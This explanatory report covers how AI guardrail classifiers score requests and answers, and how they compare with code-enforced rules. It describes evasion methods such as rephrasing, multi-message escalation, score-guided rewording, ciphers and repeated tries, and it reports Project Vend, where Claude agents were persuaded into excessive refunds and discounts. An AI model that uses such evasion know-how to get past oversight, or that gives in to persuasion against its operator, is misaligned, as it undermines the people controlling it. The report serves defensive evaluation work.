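# How AI guardrail models hold up against rephrasing, escalation and persuasion, compared with rule-based boundaries

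## What guardrail models do and what attackers try

A guardrail is a check that sits outside a language model and decides whether a request, an answer or an action may go ahead. Some guardrails are trained models that read text and estimate how likely it is to be harmful. Others are ordinary code that tests a fixed condition. Companies use both kinds with chatbots and with agents, which are language models that act through other software, because a model's own training does not reliably stop it from helping with fraud or malware. To get past a guardrail, people reword a request, spread it over several messages, or argue that it should be allowed. Trained models and fixed rules fail differently under these tactics, and the published failure rates are easy to misread because researchers count failures in several incompatible ways.

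### Where the checks sit

OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes three places to put a guardrail. An input check examines the user's request before the main model (the language model that answers the user) starts work. An output check examines the finished answer before it leaves the system. A tool check examines the main model's calls to tools, which are functions such as "pay refund", and the results of those calls. For sensitive actions, the guide adds a person who approves or rejects the call while the run is paused.

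An input check can save the computation of generating an answer, but it examines only the request, and users can disguise a request's purpose. An output check examines what the main model wrote, but the user has to wait for the check to finish. In *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the same guard consistently added more delay when it ran after the main model than before it. They also describe guards that read the main model's internal signals while it generates an answer. Installing one requires access to those signals.

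Agents make it harder to choose where to place guardrails. OpenAI warns that in a chain of agents, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer, so a step in the middle can escape both. It advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. According to *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for agents, toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails let developers place checks on inputs, outputs and execution.

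A refusal can come from three safeguards, which reports often fail to distinguish. The main model may decline because its developer trained it to, in which case the refusal comes from the same network that writes the answers. A guard model may block the exchange. This is a separate trained model, or a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, used to decide whether a request or answer should go through. A rule-based boundary may also stop the exchange. This is a fixed condition that ordinary code checks, such as a word list, a list of permitted actions or an access right.

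A block by a guardrail classifier and a refusal by the model itself can look identical from outside. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the two are distinct, but both have the same stop reason, the field in the reply that records why the text ended. A second field may name the policy area, but it can be empty.

Model rankings can also mix the effects of guard models with those of trained refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its testers reached proprietary models through the companies' own services, and ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. This setup imitates what a motivated person could do. But a proprietary model's score may partly reflect a guard model,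 while an open-weight model's score depends only on its trained refusals, so comparing the two scores doesn't show which developer trained its model better.

### One refund under three kinds of pressure

An online shop might let its assistant pay refunds of up to $500 and then face a customer who wants $900. The shop can write the limit into the assistant's instructions and rely on the main model to follow it, use a guard model to check the conversation for attempts to exceed it, or enforce it in code. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives almost exactly this rule in code, allowing the refund tool to run only if the logged-in user is John and the amount is below $500. The software denies anything that no policy permits. The example's stated requirement is refunds of $500 or less, but the software enforces the rule as written, mistake included, so a refund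 of exactly $500 fails.

**Rephrasing** means changing the wording or form of a request while keeping its meaning. The customer asks for a "goodwill adjustment", misspells "refund", or writes in another language. A guard model has to recognize the request despite the new wording, and its score may drop. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study in the European Commission's research repository, examines how 15 guard models handle typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions; simple changes of this sort could get past most of them. The refund rule checks only the amount in the tool call, which is still 900 however the customer words the message. A rule that searched messages for the word "refund" would miss a misspelling, so how well a rule withstands rephrasing depends largely on what it checks.

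**Escalation** means reaching a forbidden result through a series of messages that each look acceptable alone. The customer asks for $450 because the parcel came late, and an hour later for another $450 because the item was scratched. A guard model can notice the total only if it reads the whole conversation, since each request looks ordinary by itself. The simple rule approves both payments because each is under the limit. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a rule that addresses this by keeping a running total within a session, though the total would presumably restart at zero if the customer came back in a new session. The same system lets a rule act on a guard model's score, so a shop can combine the two designs.

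**Persuasion** adds arguments, appeals or claims of authority to get a request accepted. The customer says that a manager has already agreed, or that the rent is due. A guard model must decide whether the claim makes the request acceptable, usually with no way to check it. The code checks the login, so claiming to be John doesn't help a customer who isn't logged in as John. AWS therefore recommends putting authorization outside both the model and the application, at a checkpoint the model cannot bypass. This protects only against actions that go through the checkpoint. The assistant can still promise the customer $900 in writing, or issue it as store credit if the shop has given it a second tool for that with a looser policy.

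In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a real shop in an office, and staff talked it into bad deals. Anthropic then put a second Claude model above it as "CEO", with the power to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO granted the shopkeeper's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up the revenue entirely. Anthropic had added no guard classifiers, so the episode is evidence about main models. It is still relevant to choosing any second judge, because the CEO ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and, in Anthropic's assessment, shared many of its blind spots.

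### Counting the failures

A guard model commonly produces a score, and its operator picks a threshold, the score at or above which the guard blocks. Suppose the shop runs its guard on 1,100 messages, with these invented counts:

| Messages | Guard blocks | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts to get more than $500 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary customer messages | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

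Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches, so a guard that catches 80 of 100 has a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, so blocking 20 of 1,000 gives a rate of 2%. A lower threshold catches more harmful attempts but also blocks more ordinary customers, so neither rate means much without the other.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. A community-made version of Llama Guard correctly passed 99.4% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of the harmful ones. Its overall accuracy was 38.0%, while a guard that never blocked anything would have scored about 35%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of the ten, caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and correctly passed 91.2% of the harmless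 ones.

Recall also depends on how conversations were labelled as harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, after answering, gives a short safety verdict on its own conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures recall against the stronger classifier's labels, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

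The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get through, and the same system can have several correct rates depending on what counts as getting through. In the shop, 20 of the 100 attempts passed the guard, a rate of 20%. If the assistant itself refused 12 of those, 8% of attempts would end with a refund agreed. If the code at the refund tool then blocked the other eight, 0% would end with money paid.

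Wang and colleagues measured both of the earlier stages by sending nine sets of jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model to give what its safeguards should block) to a Llama 3 model with various guards. Llama Guard, which checked requests before they reached the model, let through 70.4% of the attacks on average. Yet only 22.7% of attacks led to an answer that a judging model gave the top harm score, compared with 23.7% when there was no guard. The low rate was almost entirely due to the main model's own refusals, though a reader who saw only the 22.7% might credit the guard.

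The choice of measure can change which guard placement looks better. A guard called GuardReasoner let 28.0% of attacks pass when it read requests and 14.1% when it read answers. Measured by harmful answers that reached the user, however, reading requests did slightly better, at 13.5% against 14.1%. The user's safety depends on whether the guard catches the attacks that the main model misses, which the guard's pass rate alone does not show.

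A looser definition of success can produce still larger gaps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three main models without guards. One attack, which translates requests into less widely used languages, had a 96.0% success rate when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when a judging model also had to find the answer specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 selected answers from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Persuasive rewriting rose to first of the eight attacks under the stricter judge, at 52.7%, but a third evaluator, a trained classifier, put it at 6.7%. The researchers had no independent labels to check which evaluator was right about individual answers.

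Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to comparing the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. They say that before anyone ranks systems or attacks by success rate, the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. This condition covers how success is defined, which harmful goals are chosen and what resources the attacker has. The judge must also measure success as defined.

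### What the attacker knows

The attacker's information is one of those resources. At the low end, the attacker learns only whether the guard blocked the request. Real services often reveal slightly more. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal comes with the policy area that triggered it, which helps honest developers handle the refusal but also gives attackers the same information.

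Evading a guard is much easier for an attacker who can also see its score. If one wording scores 0.81 and the next 0.74, the second is an improvement even though the guard blocked both, and the attacker can keep changing the text in that direction until the score falls below the threshold. An attacker who has the whole model can run it privately as often as they like and calculate which changes lower the score fastest, and the company sees none of the failed attempts. All ten guards in Young's test can be attacked this way because anyone can download them. Attackers can also practise on one model and then try the result on another that they cannot inspect, which is called a transfer attack.

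Knowing how the defense works helps an attacker less against the refund rule than against a guardrail model. A customer who has read all of the code still cannot get $900 in one call, but they learn that they can ask for $499 and then ask again.

Companies can make attackers pay for their attempts. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, and says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only in biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) and frontier model development, where its false positive rates are lowest. Users still pay if the classifier wrongly blocks a legitimate request in these areas.

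It also matters whether a test's attacks adapt to the defence. A fixed test set sends the same prompts to every guard. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable and allows comparison, but its prompts don't change when a guard blocks them, and developers may have trained on them. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of prompts from published collections and on 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The drop could be explained by leaked test prompts or by the new prompts being harder. Young wrote the new prompts to probe suspected weak points and does not claim to have proved a leak.

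An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the defence reacts. Wang and colleagues tested both fixed and adaptive multi-message attacks. When the guard model WildGuard checked the main model's answers, a fixed collection of conversations succeeded 14.8% of the time, while a system that planned and revised its messages as it went succeeded 95.0% of the time. The guard's failure explains only part of that difference, because the adaptive system was also more successful against the main model without a guard (91.0%, compared with 22.7% for the fixed collection). Adding the guard cut the fixed collection's success rate by about a third but did not reduce the adaptive system's.

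Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed tries can benefit from repeating them. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests to an older main model, Llama 2, 100 times each, with the same wording and no guard model. For half of the requests, their stricter judge counted at least one answer as a success, which a test that sent each request only once could have missed. The true share may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic, and judging 100 answers per request creates many chances for error.

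## How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most guard models today are language models that a developer has trained further, specifically to label text safe or unsafe. The label is based on a numerical score, so an attacker who wants a different label has to change that score.

### From text to score

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described a format that several later guards share. Before each check, software combines four pieces into one prompt: guidelines that number the categories of harm and explain what each allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. Llama Guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories.

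Like any language model, it writes by computing a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Only two of those scores matter for the verdict: *u*, the score for "unsafe", and *s*, the score for "safe". A short formula turns them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

The exponentials make both numbers positive, and the division puts the result between 0 and 1. The operator's software blocks the text if p(unsafe) is at or above the threshold.

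Suppose the online shop's guard reads a message from a customer trying to get a second refund for the same parcel, and computes *u* = 2.1 and *s* = 0.6 (the numbers are invented). Then exp(2.1) is about 8.17 and exp(0.6) about 1.82, so p(unsafe) = 8.17 / 9.99, or about 0.82. The shop blocks the message if its threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. If the customer rewords the message and the scores become *u* = 1.0 and *s* = 1.5, the probability drops to 0.38 and the message gets through at either threshold, although the customer still wants the same thing.

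Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both would change nothing. The gap was 1.5 for the original message and −0.5 for the reworded one. A code sample for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0, on a page hosted by NVIDIA, prints a risk probability of 0.924 for an assistant's answer about pranks, which would correspond to a gap of about 2.5.

Google's guard, *ShieldGemma* (2024), uses the same calculation with "Yes" and "No" as the two words, but adds two settings to the formula. The first is a temperature that divides the scores before the exponentials, so a temperature of 2 would turn the 0.82 above into 0.68. The second is a constant that pulls every result towards 0.5. Google's team switched both off for its reported tests, so those tests used the formula given here. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, such as hate speech or harassment, and its overall score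 is the highest of the separate results.

Some software discards the score. Mozilla.ai's library, for example, returns only Llama Guard's label, according to the documentation page *Llama Guard*. If the guard always writes the more likely of the two words, the threshold is effectively 0.5, and the operator cannot change it.

### Where the scores come from

Training adjusts the guard's network until its verdicts match a large set of labelled examples, so the developer never writes a rule for computing *u* and *s*. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of requests and answers, and the team trained on three quarters of them. In some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the guidelines and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to judge by the guidelines supplied with the text rather than by a fixed idea of harm.

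A guard model can learn misleading patterns from labelled examples. If most harmful requests in the training data begin with "how to make", the guard may learn to react to that phrase. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a countermeasure for Alibaba's guard, which was trained on more than 1.19 million examples. The team wrote pairs of requests with nearly the same sentence structure, such as one about making a bomb and one about baking a cake, so that the guard could not use the shared words to predict the label. This method addresses only the misleading patterns that the developers thought of or happened to generate.

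The verdict also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples used in training. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the guard moved some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect by training versions of the guard on different mixes and marking items as "controversial" when the versions disagreed. An operator can choose whether to treat these items as safe or unsafe.

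Whether controversial items count as safe or unsafe has a large effect on test results. The Qwen Team measured F1, a score that is high only when a guard catches most harmful items and is usually right when it flags one. On requests from a test set called Aegis, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 when controversial items counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scored 68.8 when they counted as unsafe and 81.3 when they counted as safe. The people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so some of a guard's apparent errors on a public test are disagreements about policy.

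### Five kinds of guard model

Guard models differ in what they receive as input, and this limits what they can detect.

| Kind | Example | What it reads | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | OpenAI's Moderation API | The text to be judged | The written policy |
| Fine-tuned language model | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard | Categories of harm and the conversation | Events outside the supplied text |
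| General model prompted as a judge | GPT-4 with instructions | The operator's instructions and the conversation | Events outside the supplied text; training on labelled verdicts |
| Reasoning guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | A full written policy and the content | Events outside the supplied text |
| Linear probe | Anthropic's first-stage classifier | The main model's internal activity | The written policy; any model whose internals the operator cannot access |

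**Small text classifiers** are the oldest kind. Companies built them to moderate posts on websites, and they are fast and cheap to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never sees the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining. Inan and colleagues also objected in 2023 that the moderation tools then available did not distinguish a user asking for something harmful from an assistant supplying it.

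**Fine-tuned language models** apply a language model's general knowledge to the same task. They can usually process an answer together with the request that prompted it. They are much larger than traditional classifiers but small compared with the main models they protect. Those in the families named here have roughly 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

**A general model prompted as a judge** needs instructions but no special training. Google's team tested GPT-4 this way, reading a probability from its first token as they had with ShieldGemma. GPT-4 did worse than ShieldGemma and had particular trouble telling types of harm apart, flagging 76% of the hate-speech examples as harassment as well. The team expected ShieldGemma to do better because they had drawn its training and test data from the same collection. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current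 model would do.

**Reasoning guards** write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this when given a policy and a piece of content. OpenAI trained the internal system behind it, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. An operator can change the policy and use the new version at once, and can read the reasoning to find out why a verdict went wrong. OpenAI reports that the method is slow and that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

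These kinds are becoming less distinct. NVIDIA offers a 4-billion-parameter guard that applies a user-supplied policy and can run with reasoning on or off. Granite Guardian 4.1 has the same option for reasoning.

A **linear probe** uses the main model's internal numbers, called activations, rather than the text. The main model computes thousands of activations at every token as it processes a conversation. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. A company that rents its main model through another firm's service normally can't see the activations, so it can't build a probe.

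None of the five can check a customer's claim, such as a manager's approval, unless other software adds the facts to its input.

Developers have updated these families unevenly. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, as a direct replacement for version 3.3. According to the model page on Ollama, a service for running models locally, its F1 on a group of safety tests fell from 0.81 to 0.79. On a test of judging answers against several written requirements at once, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two possible verdicts) rose from 0.46 to 0.84. The gains are therefore mostly in applying custom criteria, and an operator who wants only a standard harm check may notice little difference.

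Meta's latest guard appears to be Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes as a 12-billion-parameter model that judges both text and images. The Qwen Team tested it in October 2025. Google's newer *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the 2024 text models. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard date from October 2025. Test results for "Llama Guard" or "Granite Guardian" can refer to models released several years apart.

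### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's unusually detailed account of how to make a guard model for a narrow danger, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes two guards that work together, one for the user's input and one for the main model's output.

The work starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to restrict and to allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, restricts subjects such as acquiring and producing controlled chemicals. It allows subjects including school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also allows content about crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier has only one task and other safeguards have to deal with the rest.

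The allowed list matters as much as the restricted one. When the team added harmless training examples generated from the allowed list, robustness to attacks improved by more than 40%. These examples help because an operator has to set the threshold high enough to avoid blocking ordinary users. A guard that confuses school chemistry with weapons work needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

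Next, the team turned the lists into training data. It used a "helpful-only" model, a language model trained to assist with any request rather than refuse, to write requests across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals, since a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. The team also added harmless text from outside contractors.

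The third step, augmentation, produces disguised copies of the examples. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, places them under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the main model), applies known jailbreak techniques, and combines these changes. Each copy keeps the original's label, so the classifier is trained on the same request in many forms. The team found that more kinds of disguise generally improved the classifier's catch rate.

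More data did not always help. The team also had a language model invent new attacks for its early prototype, but left this material out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers. The supposedly harmless examples that came with it were so close to the restricted categories that they made the labels unreliable.

Training starts from a language model that has not yet been trained to refuse. A finished assistant already tends to treat certain content as harmful, such as any mention of explosives, and this interfered with the narrower definition in the constitution. Anthropic had first tried prompting general models to act as judges. In its automated tests, classifiers trained from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more attacks than a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

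The input classifier reads the whole request inside a template that states the task, then gives its verdict by predicting the next words, much as Llama Guard does. Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to teach the main model a cipher or private language, whatever the coded message contains. This is sensible because no classifier can judge the content of a message it can't decode, but it may also block people who are playing with ciphers for fun.

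### Scoring an answer while it is being written

Output is harder to classify because users expect an answer to appear word by word. A guard that waited for the full answer would either delay it or act after the user had already seen it. Anthropic's output classifier therefore produces a score after every token. A small added layer, called a linear head, converts the network's internal state at that point into one number. The team found that predicting a verdict in words was more accurate, but chose the linear head because it made it simpler to score an answer as it appeared.

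Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, using only the part written so far. Training compares the estimate at every token with the label of the full answer and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It also includes some ordinary next-word prediction so that the network does not drift too far from its original abilities.

Late in training, what counts at each token is the highest score so far. Suppose the scores after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.30. The running maximum is 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops at the third token, and the fall to 0.30 makes no difference because the user never gets a fourth. Training on the maximum matches this behaviour, but it is unstable at first, since only the highest-scoring token receives any correction. Anthropic therefore blended the two measures:

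*p* at token *t* = (1 − ω) × (score at *t*) + ω × (highest score up to *t*)

The weight ω starts at 0, so every token counts on its own, and rises steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

When an output classifier stops an answer partway, the user has already read the beginning. To measure how often harmful text gets through, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each flagged answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. Another model still judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. During public testing, a flaw in Anthropic's surrounding software also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

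Anthropic's classifier forecasts the label of the whole answer, whereas the Qwen Team designed the streaming version of Qwen3Guard to locate the token at which an answer becomes harmful. To label the training data, the team had several language models continue each unsafe answer from every point in it. They marked a point as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were flagged and a separate judge also found the text up to that point unsafe. In use, the guard flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe, so a single misclassified token doesn't cut the answer off. The streaming version scored about two F1 points lower than the version that reads the whole answer. In 86% of the test answers, the first flagged token fell in the sentence where human readers had placed the start of the harm.

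### What changed in January 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and the main model puts them together. The input classifier may not recognize the pieces. In the other, the attacker gets the main model to answer in substitute names or metaphors. The output classifier reads only the answer, which can look innocent without the request that set up the substitutions.

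The remedy was an **exchange classifier**, a guard model that reads the request and the answer together. It judges the request first, then checks the answer against the request in batches of tokens as the main model writes it. The request can change what an answer means, for example by assigning a second meaning to each flavouring the answer mentions. Anthropic did not need to train a new model, because its existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. In testing by hired attackers, it had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the older pair of classifiers. It also needed about 50% more computing, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

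To reduce compute, the team arranged the classifiers in two stages, a design called a cascade. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic, passing anything suspicious to a stronger second stage that uses more. The first stage doesn't refuse requests by itself, so its threshold can be low even if that causes many false alarms. This design saves compute because the large majority of exchanges never reach the second stage, but attacks that the first stage misses don't reach it either.

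Anthropic's first cascade used a small language model for screening. In the final system a linear probe does this work. At each token *t* it computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = **W** · **a** + *b*

Here **a** is the list of the main model's activations at that token, **W** is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The curve is the same as in the formula for p(unsafe), with *z* in place of the gap *u* − *s*. The main model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

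Such a simple formula performs well only with careful training, because each training conversation has a single label, yet a harmful answer often opens with several harmless sentences. Suppose two answers have the same opening, but one later turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless.

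Cunningham and colleagues averaged *z* over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single spike would not get an answer flagged. They also gave each position a weight in training that grows with the exponential of its averaged *z*, so a position at +3 counts about 1,100 times (exp(7)) as much as one at −4. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for a low *z* at the harmless start of a harmful conversation, but penalises it heavily for a high *z* in a harmless one. Each change lowered the attack success rate on a fixed collection of past jailbreaks, and the two together lowered it further. The probe also worked best with activations from all of the main model's layers.

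In that test the probe did nearly as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. This makes it better suited to escalating conversations than to refusing them. The final system combines both judgements on escalated conversations:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives 1.2 and the second-stage classifier gives −2.0 (again invented numbers), the result is 0.66 − 0.90 = −0.24, or a probability of about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the conversation is allowed, whereas the probe alone would have given 0.77 and blocked it. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without affecting users, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier.

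OpenAI also uses small classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner reviews. In areas such as biology and self-harm, these classifiers select by subject, while Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack or of harmful content. Identifying a subject is easier than detecting an attack or harm, but filtering by subject sends many innocent biology questions to the second stage, and an attacker could try to disguise the subject.

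A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic presumably has to retrain its probe when it replaces its main model. A guard that reads text can be reused with a different main model. IBM advertises that Granite Guardian can run alongside any language model.

### A function of the attacker's own words

All of these guards block when *f*(policy, conversation) is at or above a threshold. Training fixes *f*, and the operator chooses the threshold and, in some designs, the policy. The attacker controls much of the conversation by writing the user's messages, which in turn influence the main model's answer.

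The shop's refund rule also computes a function of its input, but a person wrote that function and its input is a single amount. How a guard model responds to changes of wording comes from its training examples, not from a written rule, and those examples cover a small part of what a person could write.

Llama Guard receives its written policy and the conversation as one text. Markers show where each begins, but the network has only learned to treat the two differently, and no mechanism prevents words in the conversation from affecting how it applies the policy. A linear probe takes activations as input instead of text, but the main model computes those activations from the same conversation. An attacker can therefore change a guard's score by choosing different words, without access to the guard, its policy or its threshold.

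## Rephrasing the same request

Guard models learn surface cues from their training examples, and rewording a request can remove those cues without changing its meaning. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that guards often relied too heavily on particular keywords and performed much worse when those keywords changed.

### How bluntness affects the score

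In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested guard models on 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request had one version that only implied the aim, one that stated it plainly and one that stated it bluntly. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard blocked 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages, then counted how many of the 647 requests it blocked in each version.

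| Guard model | Blunt | Plain | Indirect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% |

The main model's own refusals also weakened. Over eight tries at each request, Google's Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these through, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which did best, let 153 through. The guard and the main model therefore tend to miss the same requests.

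Models still gave harmful answers to most of the requests when they were phrased indirectly. Karne had two graders judge the answers against the original request instead of the softened wording, since a milder request may be reasonable to answer. Both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%.

Karne also tested the cause by changing Qwen3Guard's internal activations while leaving the text alone. Karne computed the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt versions of requests, then added it while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard then flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. When Karne computed the difference from harmless requests rewritten in the same three ways, the guard still flagged 96%. The guard seems to treat bluntness as a sign of harm, whatever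 the subject, although this evidence comes from one kind of intervention on one guard.

Linear probes have the same weakness. Karne's two probes caught 21% and 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. After the researchers removed telltale words, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, where guessing would give 0.5. The probes were then ranking harmful texts below harmless ones almost every time. But deleting words also deletes some of the meaning, so this is a harsher test than rephrasing.

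### Two refusals, two verdicts

Guards that judge answers are sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of an assistant declining a request in two ways. A guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a probability of 0.41, so the values of p(unsafe) are 0.02 and 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator's software passes the first refusal and blocks the second, although neither contains anything harmful.

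The gap between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" moved from about −3.9 to +0.4. The word "unsafe" in the second sentence may have caused the change, though a single pair can't establish that. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would classify this refusal as safe, but other pairs of equivalent sentences would have scores on either side of the new threshold.

Researchers use two measures to describe this instability. The **score spread** is how widely the guard's scores vary across a set of paraphrases, for example the highest minus the lowest. The **flip rate** is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. With a threshold of 0.5, a set with scores between 0.48 and 0.52 can contain a flip, but a set with scores between 0.55 and 0.95 can't, even though its spread is much wider.

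The flip rate also depends on the number of paraphrases per message. If the online shop rewords each of 20 messages ten times, and six of the messages have one rewording that changes the verdict, the flip rate is 30%, although only 6 of the 200 rewordings (3%) changed a verdict. The 30% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. The same model paraphrased the answers and then filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. They scored the results with a smaller and a larger version of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Of the answers that a guard had rated at least 0.75 safe, fewer than 1% flipped to unsafe when paraphrased. Of those it had rated 0.25 or lower, 36% to 75% flipped to safe, depending on the guard. Rewording an unsafe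 answer, as an attacker would, therefore often made it look safe.

The rates for unsafe answers are uncertain. Three of the six are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that they were calculated from few answers. On a standard test with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted met the study's own cut-off for similarity in meaning. In one of the study's examples, "Don't let anyone in" is reworded as "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorized people in, so a different verdict may be correct. The same problem arises whenever a rewording turns a harmful request into a legitimate one.

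Their hand-checked paraphrases are better evidence. The researchers wrote a set of refusals in different styles and scored each one after many different user prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average safety score above 0.95, but these averages hid near-total reversals on individual prompts. For most of the refusals, the score after at least one prompt differed by more than 0.9 from the standard refusal's score.

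### Typos, disguises and veiled wording

In *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez distinguished changes to a request from material added to fool the guard. They started with 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and gave them to 13 guard models and to a general model with two sets of instructions. The changes were typos in keywords, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions, such as euphemisms. The figures for missed prompts below assume that the attacker picks the most effective variant of each prompt, though the researchers tested only one veiled version of each.

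| Change | Harmful prompts missed by Llama Guard 3 8B | Harmful prompts missed by four Granite Guardian models | Harmless prompts flagged by the Granite models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 0–1% | 1–3% |
| Typos | 20% | 0–5% | 7–62% |
| Disguised keywords | About 30% | 0–7% | 0–99% |
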